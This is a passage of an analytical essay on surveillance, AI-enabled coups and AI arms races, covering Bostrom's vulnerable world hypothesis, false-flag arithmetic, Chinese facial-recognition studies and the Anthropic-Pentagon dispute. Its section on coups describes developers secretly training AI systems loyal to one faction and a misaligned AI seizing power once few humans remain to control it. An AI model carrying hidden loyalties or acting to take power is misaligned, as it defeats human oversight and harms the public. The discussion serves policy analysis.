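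Filters can stop an epidemic only if they are in enough of the places where people infect one another. Suppose each infected person infects three others, all indoors, and filters prevent 80% of infections in the rooms that have them. If half of infections would otherwise happen in those rooms, each case still leads to 3 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 1.8 more, and the epidemic grows. To bring that number below one, the rooms with filters would have to be where more than 83% of infections would otherwise happen. Partial coverage still slows the spread, which leaves more time for a vaccine.

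Reaching that coverage would be slow and expensive. Owners would have to buy equipment for millions of buildings and then pay for electricity, maintenance and replacement filters. A new virus can spread around the world in weeks, so most of the equipment would have to be installed before anyone detected the virus. Good masks are easier to provide because a government can store them and hand them out in days, but they only help if people wear them.

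Clean air also does nothing about contaminated food or water, diseases spread by insects, or attacks on crops and livestock. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defensive technology partly because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. Their argument is more convincing for this wide range of threats than for respiratory viruses, where one defence works against many pathogens.

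Governments still seem to be neglecting safer defences such as filters and masks. Digital Watch's *UK Defence Innovation opens Biosecurity Frontiers competition with up to £2 million* describes a British competition that invites ideas for "non-pharmaceutical protective systems", but these share the money with disease monitoring and AI for diagnostics and vaccines. The AI Biosecurity Lab has up to 150 times as much funding, and its initial plans do not mention filters or masks. Other budgets may cover them, and vaccines remain necessary for the threats that filters can't stop. But a government worried about both pandemics and the side effects of preventing them would do well to spend more on clean air, and to begin its vaccine work with diseases that already exist.

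## Monitoring systems and the power of those who run them

Air filters and vaccines limit the harm after somebody has released a pathogen. A government could also monitor people to try to catch an attacker beforehand. Monitoring is attractive as a defence because it could work against attacks with a virus, a bomb or a computer. But the operator also learns a great deal about everybody else, so the main danger is abuse by the people who run the system.

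### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known argument that civilisation might need mass monitoring is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

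His main example is "easy nukes", a scenario in which anyone could make an atomic bomb from a battery, some glass and a piece of metal. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. If the simpler materials were enough, governments could not get rid of them all, and sooner or later somebody would destroy a city out of hatred, for ransom or out of curiosity.

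The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, new capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation Bostrom means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

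- States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it almost impossible for an individual or small group to do something that over 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when they involve vital national security interests.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

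Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | What causes the devastation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that people in the apocalyptic residual carry it out | Easy nukes |
| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, have an incentive to cause it | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate |
| 2b | Very many actors have an incentive to do slight damage that adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real kind |
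| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and people use it in good faith | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |

Mass surveillance mainly addresses Type 1 vulnerabilities. It would do little about states tempted to strike first, and Bostrom thinks it could even make them more dangerous, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments with strong control over their own people.

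He argues for preventive policing, which aims to catch everyone who begins preparing an attack, because he thinks the alternatives fall short. Secrecy fails because other scientists rediscover the idea. Controls on materials fail if the ingredients are everywhere, and the threat of punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die. Halving the number of such people might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because for some technologies one person is enough to cause a catastrophe.

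Bostrom imagines everybody wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can question the wearer or send the police. Wearers may remove the tag only in places that already have enough sensors. If the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of global GDP.

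Bostrom does not propose the tag as a policy, and he chose its Orwellian name to remind readers how else a government could use it. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He claims that the possibility of a black ball is a reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, and that this reason is stronger the more likely the hypothesis is to be true. But he does not judge whether it outweighs the dangers, which include making despots safe from rebellion. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks for some laboratory staff, but warns that these cover only some of the threats.

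The economist Robin Hanson was more sceptical of the idea. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), he doubted that technology is steadily making mass destruction easier for small groups, and warned of the dangers of relying too much on governance. The trial in which language models barely helped laboratory novices gives him some support so far. Trained experts are a greater worry, but there are far fewer of them to monitor.

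### What AI changes

Before AI, a secret police force needed people to do the listening. Watching one person around the clock takes three eight-hour shifts, so watching everyone would take more watchers than there are people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 100,000 informants, too few to follow everyone at once in a country of roughly 16 million.

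Cameras and phones made recording cheap long ago, but unless someone watches a recording live, it is useful only after a crime. AI can do this watching by transcribing conversations, recognising faces and deciding whether a person should look. At $140 per person, monitoring 330 million people, about the population of the United States, would cost about $46 billion a year, which a rich government could afford.

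The operator also needs fewer people to cooperate. Anyone who listens to recordings might object, resign or talk to a journalist. In 2013 one contractor, Edward Snowden, revealed how much data the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected on ordinary people. If AI did most of the listening, a small, carefully chosen team could run the system, and outsiders would find it much harder to learn what it was searching for.

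### One flag in 334

Monitoring people has the same false-alarm problem as screening DNA orders: plotters are so rare that even an extremely accurate detector would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose that 1,000 of the 330 million people are planning a mass killing. This is about three in a million, and Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. The detector catches 99% of plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else:

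- true flags: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990
- false flags: 329,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 330,000

About one in 334 people the system flags is a plotter. A real detector would probably be less accurate, because there have been too few such plots to train an AI on.

The authorities can't arrest 330,000 people when each has only a 0.3% chance of being a plotter, but they also can't ignore a list that contains nearly every plotter in the country. They need more information about each person, and the obvious way to get it is to read private messages, question friends and search homes. If each investigation takes one officer ten working days, the whole list would occupy about 15,000 officers for a year. AI could do much of the reading, which would reduce the officer time needed and so remove one of the practical limits on such investigations.

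The follow-up might work quite well. A further check with the same accuracy, whose errors were independent of the detector's, would leave about 980 plotters and 330 innocent people, so three flags in four would be correct. But the state would have investigated the private lives of a third of a million people who did nothing wrong. It would also have to repeat the process, and if the detector ran every month and made new mistakes each time, it would produce about four million false flags a year.

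Making the detector less sensitive would spare most of these people. If it caught half the plotters and wrongly flagged one innocent person in 100,000, it would flag 500 plotters and 3,300 innocent people. That could be sensible for ordinary crime, but it would miss 500 plotters, and the case for monitoring everyone rests on the assumption that a few could devastate civilisation. Even the original detector misses ten. Operators who take the threat seriously will therefore want more data, such as sound from inside homes, to miss fewer plotters without flagging more innocent people.

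A frightened public might go along with this. Bostrom expects that after easy nukes had destroyed a few great cities, people would support a policy that locked up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. The detector in the example flags 333 innocent people for every plotter. If engineers cut the share of innocent people it flags to 0.03%, it would reach Bostrom's ratio, and the government would still be jailing about 99,000 innocent people.

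Collecting more data doesn't always make monitoring more effective. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an American government watchdog, examined the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records and found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Modern AI might get more out of the same records than the analysts of the time did, but the finding is a good reason to ask for evidence that a monitoring system works before expanding it.

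### From monitoring to seized power

Abuse of a monitoring system often begins with function creep, the use of a system for purposes beyond the one that justified building it. In 2020 Singapore introduced TraceTogether, an app and token that recorded who had been near whom, and ministers assured people that its data was only for tracing COVID-19 contacts. In January 2021 the government acknowledged that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations and had already used it in a murder case. After public criticism, parliament restricted this use to seven categories of serious crime. Function creep is hard to stop as it happens because the new use can serve a good purpose, such as catching a murderer, but Singapore's response shows that a legislature can partly reverse it.

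Bostrom thinks near-total surveillance could arrive without any crisis, because each addition would be convenient or popular. Companies want to target advertisements, parents want to protect children from abuse, and authoritarian governments want to suppress their opponents.

A system built to find plotters is also well suited to finding political opponents. A few people who meet privately, avoid the telephone and talk about bringing down the government could be terrorists or the founders of a political party. Opposition movements are weakest when they are small, and they have usually survived that stage because the authorities knew little about them. In the 1960s the FBI justified its wiretaps on Martin Luther King by pointing to suspected communists among his advisers. It then used what it learned about his private life to try to discredit him. Agents had to listen to the recordings, so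 the FBI could do this to relatively few people.

Surveillance alone does not give anyone control of a country. Britain has had millions of security cameras for decades and is still a democracy. Somebody also has to arrest the people that surveillance identifies and suppress the protests that follow, which can fail if officials refuse to carry out the orders. In August 1991, hardliners tried to overthrow the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. At one point they held all three briefcases used to authorise a nuclear launch, according to a work that Bostrom cites. Their coup collapsed within days, partly because an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

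AI could remove this obstacle by replacing the officials. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes how a small group might seize power once AI can do the work of soldiers, police and civil servants. A leader could openly deploy AI systems loyal to him personally. A developer could secretly train systems to serve one faction, and this loyalty might stay hidden even after the government had installed the systems across the armed forces. Or a few people could have sole access to the strongest systems and use them to plan a coup that nobody else has the means to detect.

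All these dangers are greater if the same group also runs the monitoring. The group could see which officers were wavering and replace them before they could refuse. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* adds that such a plot would make it easy for a misaligned AI to take power itself, because the plotters would have few humans left to keep it under control.

A regime of this kind might last much longer than earlier dictatorships, because many of the usual ways to remove a dictator begin with people conspiring in private, and a monitoring system could end that fairly soon. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors that AI-driven surveillance "might enable an unshakable totalitarian regime". This is speculation about systems that don't exist yet. Dictators also fall because of lost wars, quarrels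 over the succession and economic failure, which surveillance may not prevent.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on whether AI monitoring helps a government suppress opposition comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of government purchases with reports of unrest in different parts of the country. The data covered 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 (ScienceBlog, *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*).

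Local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their area. Democracy Digest reports that the buyers included municipal police departments, and quotes the economist Martin Beraja as saying that the technology seems "effective in chilling unrest".

It was harder to show that the purchases reduced later protest, because places that buy cameras differ from places that don't. Beraja and colleagues therefore used variation in the weather, which affects how much people protest but is outside local governments' control. Weather that normally favours protest led to less protest in places where the authorities had already bought more facial-recognition AI.

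Companies with government contracts also went on to develop more software for both government and commercial customers, and became more likely to export. MIT News describes the result as a cycle in which the technology both quells dissent and increases the country's capacity for innovation. A democracy that paid companies to build a defensive monitoring system would probably strengthen its surveillance industry in the same way, though it might not use the products against protesters.

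The study's records of unrest come from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. If the local governments that bought cameras also became better at keeping protests out of the news, the data would show a decline even if the number of protests stayed the same. The study also can't separate the effect of using cameras to identify protesters from the effects of whatever else the police did with their new equipment. And fewer protests in a prefecture (a unit of local government) don't make a regime unshakable. In November 2022, after years of such purchases, protests against COVID-19 restrictions broke out in several Chinese cities, and the government abandoned most of the restrictions within weeks.

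*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), a later paper by the same four economists, examined sales abroad. It found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import facial-recognition AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. It found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States. The purchases also coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions, although governments already becoming more repressive might simply have bought more of the technology.

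### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government that wants to interpret recordings of its own population may depend on a private company's model, which gives the company a chance to refuse. In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) clashed over this.

On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. Anthropic accepted that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions, and it supported lawful foreign intelligence work. But it would not allow the department to use its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, neither of which had been part of its contracts. On surveillance, Amodei argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. American agencies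 can buy, without a warrant, records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI can assemble these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal. According to TechRadar's *We cannot in good conscience accede to their request*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until that Friday to provide full access. He threatened to declare the company a "supply chain risk" and to force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Tom's Hardware's *Claude won't be allowed to engage in mass surveillance* reports that a $200 million contract was also at stake.

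Anthropic refused. On 27 February Hegseth announced that he was ordering the designation (Anthropic, *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, 2026). The government had never before applied that label to an American company, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic vs Pentagon*. The formal letter arrived on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called the decision legally unsound and said that the company would challenge it in court. He also said that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department, so it didn't affect the vast majority of customers. The two sides still cooperated in some areas, and by October they were jointly vetting the organisations that could use Anthropic's least restricted cyber models.

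These statements don't show that the department planned to use Claude to monitor Americans. The two sides disagreed about who sets the limits when a use is legal but, in the supplier's view, dangerous. The department reasonably argued that elected governments and courts, not companies, should decide what the armed forces may do. But if Amodei is right about the purchased records, a promise to stay within the law would still allow a great deal of surveillance.

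The episode suggests that a company's refusal is a weak safeguard. The government could punish the company, buy from a competitor with fewer objections, or run an open-weight model on its own computers. Refusal still slows a monitoring plan and makes it more public. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about coups that nobody notices in time, so publicity could help even when refusal doesn't stop the plan.

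### Watching chokepoints instead of people

A chokepoint is something that every attacker of a certain kind needs and few suppliers provide. DNA synthesis is one, and suppliers can screen orders for dangerous sequences without knowing anything about the rest of a customer's life. Large clusters of AI chips are another. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "off switch", the technical and legal capacity to monitor the most advanced AI development and halt it if necessary. This is possible because training such systems currently takes many thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide.

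Watching fewer people also reduces the base-rate problem. The 10,000 false alarms a year in the DNA-screening example would be far fewer than 330,000, and each would concern one order instead of somebody's whole private life.

A register of chips is a poor tool for finding political opponents, because it does not record what people say. But an operator who wanted to abuse the system could refuse chips to rivals and quietly exempt his own projects, which would leave him with sole access to the strongest AI. Barnett and Scher seem to recognise this problem. They rate the risk of a harmful lock-in, such as a stable authoritarian regime, as medium under their own plan, the same as under light regulation and lower than under an American project to dominate AI. Inspectors from rival countries would help, because they would have a strong motive to look for secret exemptions.

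An operator could also extend the monitoring from AI training to everyday use. People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their politics, and chatbots run on the same kinds of chips used for training. It would therefore be very important to have a rule that lets inspectors measure how much computing a data centre does but bars them from reading what its customers write.

Chokepoints can also disappear. Better algorithms may let developers train dangerous models on fewer chips, and in the easy-nukes example there is no chokepoint.

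### Cryptography that reveals only violations

Cryptography can let a monitor check data without seeing most of it. In a private comparison, two parties find out which items appear on both of their lists and learn nothing about the rest. SecureDNA uses related methods to screen DNA orders against a list of hazards while keeping both the customer's sequence and the list confidential. A data centre's operator could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the centre had stayed under a limit on training without revealing what it had computed.

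These methods protect people from an operator who wants to browse their data, but less well from one who decides what the system searches for. In 2021 Apple announced a system that would compare photographs being uploaded to iCloud with a list of known images of child abuse. Apple would learn nothing about an account until around 30 pictures had matched. Critics replied that a government could demand that Apple add other images to the list, such as a banned political poster, and the system would then identify people who had those images just as reliably. Apple promised to refuse such demands, but abandoned the plan in December 2022.

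One remedy is to require outside approval for every addition to the list. This is easier for lists of DNA sequences, where biologists can argue about whether a sequence is dangerous, than for secret lists of suspects.

To recognise a plot to kill people, the system also has to judge a person's behaviour rather than check it against a list, and the judgement will often be wrong. Even behind perfect encryption, the detector described earlier would reveal the private lives of 330,000 innocent people, because it would count them all as violations. The cryptography works well for narrow rules but adds much less protection to a general search for plotters, where people would need it most.

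### Dividing control

Bostrom suggests designing a surveillance system so that several independent bodies must give permission before it operates. For example, five institutions could each hold part of a digital key. If each has an independent 10% chance of being willing to take part in an abuse, the chance that all five are willing is one in 100,000. If any three parts are enough to operate the system, the chance that at least three institutions are willing is about 0.9%.

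Requiring all five institutions would be safer but impractical in an emergency. If each had a 5% chance of being unreachable, the system would fail to start 23% of the time. Requiring any three would reduce this to about 0.1%, so three of five looks like a reasonable compromise.

The figures depend heavily on the institutions being independent. If one president appointed the heads of all five, the chance of an abuse could be close to the 10% for a single institution. The institutions might also stop checking. Between 1979 and 2012, the secret American court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications. Its defenders point out that judges often demanded changes before approving a request, so the low rejection rate makes them look more compliant than they were. But judges who mostly hear the government's side, in secret, are poorly placed to notice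 a gradual abuse.

Ordinary citizens could also take part. In one of Bostrom's variations, a hundred randomly chosen people watch an anonymous recording, and the authorities receive the recording and the person's identity only if at least ten of the viewers think it deserves investigation. An abusive operator couldn't appoint all of these people, but he could choose which recordings they saw. He could also change the software, unless the other institutions controlled the updates and had staff who could read the code. None of these arrangements would hold for long against an operator who already had the army's support, so they have to stop him before he gets it. Buterin opposes this kind of central control altogether.

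Bostrom replies to people who would rather wait that a monitoring system takes years to build, while a black ball might leave only days to respond. A government could build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, though he accepts that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". He adds that building it carefully in a calm period might lower the overall risk of totalitarianism if it kept frightened politicians from building a worse system during a crisis.

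He is probably right that a crisis is a bad time to design safeguards. But a government could prepare many of them without building the cameras. It could decide now which institutions would have to agree, what would count as a violation and when the powers would expire. This would leave the country less ready for a sudden Type 1 threat, but the next president would inherit a set of rules instead of a working system for watching everyone.

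## Arms races justified as defence

A government's monitoring system may frighten its own citizens, while powerful defences against other countries may frighten those countries into building more powerful systems of their own. According to premise 4 of the objection, fear and competition will lead people to deploy a dangerous defensive AI before anyone can rule out that it will turn on those it protects. Political scientists developed most of the theory behind this premise long before AI, and in 2026 AI companies and governments began to provide some evidence for it.

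### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the standard account of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states rarely have such harmless options. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open. A navy strong enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, so those countries had reason to worry whatever Britain intended.

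How bad the dilemma gets depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage. In an arms race, this affects the cost of keeping up. Suppose a rival spends $100 million on forces that could attack, and each side can offset the other's increases at half the cost. The responses are $50 million, $25 million and so on, and total spending never passes $200 million. If offsetting an increase instead costs 20% more than the increase itself, each response is larger than the last and the race has no natural end. The balance between attack and defence also affects crises, because a state that would do much better by striking first may not dare to wait.

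Governments act on what they believe about the balance between attack and defence, and they can be wrong. In 1914 the European powers thought that whoever attacked first would win quickly, so they hurried to mobilise. But trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks that if the governments had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches rather than into enemy territory.

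The dilemma also depends on whether other states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fort can't be used to invade another country. Egypt used anti-aircraft missiles, which look almost as harmless, to cover its attack on Israel in 1973. When the difference is clear, peaceful states can recognise one another, and an aggressor gives warning because it has to build offensive weapons before it can attack. Jervis combines the two variables into four possible worlds.

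| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | Arms races are likely, and both sides are tempted to strike first | States still alarm one another, but can often find levels of arms that suit both |
| **Weapons look different** | Aggression is possible, but usually gives warning | Peaceful states have little reason to fear one another |

In "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978), Robert Jervis wrote that for most of history, attacking was usually harder than defending, but defensive and offensive preparations were hard to tell apart because the armies that supported forts could also attack.

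### Where AI fits

Powerful AI mostly belongs in the top row of the table. A model that finds flaws in a country's own power grid can also find them in a rival's. The data centre looks the same from outside in both cases, so satellites that can count missile silos can't show what a model is working on. A peaceful state therefore has trouble proving that it is peaceful. An aggressor may give no warning, because it can switch to attack by changing the model's instructions. Air filters and verified software belong in the bottom row, since nobody can attack a neighbour with them.

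It is less clear whether AI favours offence or defence, and the example of 1914 suggests that governments may guess wrong. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that the question is worth settling, because people have used "offence-defence balance" to mean relative cost, the extent of the damage and the difficulty of an attack, among other things, and because the goal is to help defenders whichever side has the advantage. That is good advice for choosing what to build, but a government deciding whether it can safely wait during a crisis needs to know whether the other side would gain by striking first.

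States can make their intentions a little clearer by reporting the software flaws they find. Jervis observes that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. A secret flaw is this kind of weapon, because it becomes useless once the software's owner learns of it and repairs it. A state that reports flaws to the maker of a program its rivals also use gives up a means of attacking them. But outsiders can't tell how many other flaws it has kept secret.

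Some defensive research would look like preparation for attack even to a well-informed observer. Generous, Cook and Pruet, of the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) that the United States can't know what threats a rival's AI might invent unless it tries to invent them itself, on a very large scale. AI agents could generate and test a thousand new methods for factoring large numbers, which might break codes, in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. At that price, even ideas that will almost certainly fail are worth trying.

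They also suggest preparing a wide range of ways to retaliate, in case a breakthrough defeats the country's existing nuclear forces, and they acknowledge that this could start "a destabilizing arms race". Each proposal is a reasonable precaution, but an analyst in Beijing would correctly see an American weapons laboratory using AI to search for new weapons.

### What happens as both sides spend more

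An arms race that favours attackers at first can later favour defenders. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) used simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered flaws. In both, when attacker and defender increase their investment, the growth favours the attacker while investment is low and the defender once it is high. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

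If an attacker and a software owner get better at finding flaws at the same rate, the attacker can benefit at first and the owner later. In a simplified example, a program has ten flaws. The attacker and the owner search equally well and independently, the owner repairs everything it finds, and the attacker needs one flaw that the owner missed. If each side has a 1% chance of finding any given flaw, the attacker succeeds about 9% of the time. At 10% the attacker's chance of success is 61%, and at 50% it is 94%. It then falls to 61% when each side finds 90% of the flaws, and to 9% when each finds 99%.

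If AI scales up both searches and the owner repairs what it finds, the middle of the race is therefore dangerous and the end is fairly safe, which seems to be a reason to get through the middle quickly. But if the owner repairs only half of what it finds, the attacker's chance at the 99% level is 99.9%, and better searching by both sides makes things steadily worse. Judging by the figures for Anthropic and its partners, owners seem to have repaired far less than half of the flaws by the autumn of 2026.

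Organisations within one country will also be at different points on the curve. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that big technology companies are willing to pay for the best defences and that their customers get some of the benefit. But many of those customers also run their own software, which needs separate investment. A large cloud provider could be near the safe end while a hospital using its services is still in the dangerous middle.

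Other technologies may never come to favour the defender. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe found wide variation between technologies, with missiles probably favouring the attacker. It suggests that some uses of AI could also favour the attacker, since even an excellent protein model might not be enough to find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

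*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which states do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one. This contradicts the usual view that states are worse off the more the balance favours attack. When attack has a moderate advantage, states have to spend heavily to deter each other, and any war is large. A strong advantage for attack makes war more likely, but the wars are shorter and smaller. Even a short war could be catastrophic if it involved engineered pathogens. But if the model is right, a modest improvement in defence could sometimes leave states worse off, by reducing a strong attack advantage to a moderate one.

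### Two states that would both prefer restraint

A simple game shows how two states can end up in a race that neither wants. Each state either holds back or builds AI that could reach into the other's territory. The table gives one state's payoffs in arbitrary units, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | The other restrains | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3 | 0 |
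| **Build** | 2 | 1 |

Both states like mutual restraint best. The danger is the 0, which a state gets if it restrains itself and the other doesn't. If p is the probability that the other state restrains itself, the expected payoffs are:

- restrain: 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p
- build: 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p

Restraint is the better choice if p, the probability that the other state also holds back, is above 50%. At 60%, restraint has an expected value of 1.8, compared with 1.6 for building. At 40%, the values are 1.2 for restraint and 1.4 for building. A fairly small loss of trust is therefore enough to make two peaceful states build, and each will then see the other's programme as proof that it was right to worry. Since outsiders can't see how a state uses its models, any estimate of p is mostly guesswork.

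Now suppose that building alone is worth 4, because the state that does it could dominate the other. Building is then worth 1 + 3p, which is always 1 more than restraint, so the states could still race even if they trusted each other completely. Jervis notes that players may cooperate even in such a game if they expect to play it indefinitely, because each can punish the other later. But a state with a large enough lead to disarm the other permanently would no longer face that threat.

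Passive protection changes the game by raising the payoff of the exposed state, the one that holds back while the other builds. If building alone again has a payoff of 2, and clean air, verified software and well-stocked repair depots raise the exposed state's payoff from 0 to 2, then restraint has an expected payoff of 2 + p, where p is the chance that the other state also holds back. Building has an expected payoff of only 1 + p, so restraint is always better. Weaker protection that raises the exposed state's payoff to 0.5 still lowers the trust a state needs to choose restraint from 50% to about 33%. Jervis considers the fear of being exploited the strongest driver of the dilemma, and observes that states that can survive being cheated have time to wait and see what others do.

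But even with protection, if the payoff for building alone is still 4, restraint is better than building only when the other state is more likely than not to build. A state would therefore be most tempted to build when it expected the other to hold back. Good protection might also lower the payoff for building alone, since a well-protected country is harder to dominate. If it fell to 3 or less, restraint would again always be better.

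The result also depends on which options people consider. In 1903 a British army memorandum compared the consequences if Britain, Russia or both built railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the option of neither building one.

### The case for getting ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, considered and rejected the possibility that neither side would build superintelligence. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that AI would soon automate AI research and compress many years of progress into one. A lead of a year or two could then, he wrote, be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. It might even neutralise an opponent's nuclear weapons, because a superintelligent military could locate missile submarines, sabotage launchers and build far better missile defences.

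He thought a treaty would be unstable. Two countries that each have thousands of nuclear warheads can tolerate some cheating, because a few hundred more change little. With AI, a country that secretly broke an agreement might gain a decisive advantage within months. He feared what the Chinese government would do with that advantage, and wanted the United States and its allies to get far enough ahead that they could offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits.

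He also thinks a lead would improve safety. A country two years ahead can stop for six months to solve an alignment problem, while one two months ahead probably won't. So people who worry about misalignment should want the more careful side to have a comfortable lead.

Amodei made a related argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only temporarily, by building quickly, protecting its supply chain and limiting its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer AI's benefits to countries that supported it. It could then grow until its remaining opponents had more to gain by joining than by competing.

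These arguments are serious, and people can accept them without wanting conquest. But they raise the value of building alone, and that change made racing unavoidable in the two-state example. A Chinese adviser persuaded by them would have to recommend a Chinese lead, and two countries can't both be a year ahead.

Missile defence shows most clearly how hard it is to separate defence from offence. Nuclear deterrence works because each side can destroy the other's cities in retaliation. A state that could shoot down missiles aimed at its cities could threaten its rival without fearing retaliation, so Jervis classes the defence of cities as offensive under deterrence. This was one reason the United States and the Soviet Union limited such systems in a 1972 treaty. If China believed that American AI was about to make Chinese missiles useless, it would have a strong incentive to act before that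 happened.

A lead also makes AI safer only if the leading country is willing to give up some of it to be more careful. In September 2026 Trump estimated the American lead over China at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, gave it as a reason for not slowing down or sharing technology. Aschenbrenner's plan requires a later president to decide that the same lead gives the country time to slow down.

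### Rivals who would rather sabotage than lose

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that rivals would sabotage any state that came close to AI dominance. The rivals might start with spying and covert interference in training, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The threat should deter states from bidding for dominance, because each knows its bid would probably fail. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments strengthen this deterrent by making the threats clear, keeping data centres away from cities and agreeing to inspections.

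The analogy with nuclear weapons is weakest on timing. A country with missile submarines can wait until an attack has happened and still retaliate, so it doesn't have to act on an ambiguous warning. Under MAIM, a rival has to act before the leader succeeds, and nobody knows how to identify the right moment. If the rival waits too long, its sabotage may no longer work. In Jervis's terms, this gives both sides a reason to strike early, which is what made 1914 so dangerous.

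MAIM is also a problem for defensive AI. The data centre that trains a model for protecting hospitals could train one for disabling a rival's army, and the rival may not be able to tell which model is being trained. A country that sincerely wanted protection could therefore provoke an attack on its own infrastructure. Inspections could reduce this danger if they let a state show how much computing it was using without revealing its defences. The prediction that rivals would attack could also be wrong. A nuclear-armed country might easily deter others from bombing its data centres, and cyberattacks alone might only delay its AI development.

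Buterin objects that a race risks conflict while it lasts and leaves the winner with enough power to become a tyrant. Amodei's coalition partly addresses this, because several democracies would have to work together. But most of the leading Western AI companies are American, so the US government could end up controlling the coalition. Amodei's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that a company may have little say over how the government uses a lead the company helped to create.

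Aschenbrenner would answer that refusing to race doesn't prevent centralisation if China wins. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how likely China is to race regardless of what the United States does. If China is almost certain to race, p is close to zero and restraint achieves little without good passive protection. If China is mainly reacting to American programmes, racing for a lead could create the threat it was meant to counter.

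### Has competition made AI companies less careful?

Companies face a similar choice to states, and the public can see more of what companies do. The clearest evidence that competition weakens caution comes from Anthropic, which had pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026; Transformer, *The end of voluntary pauses*, 2026). Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

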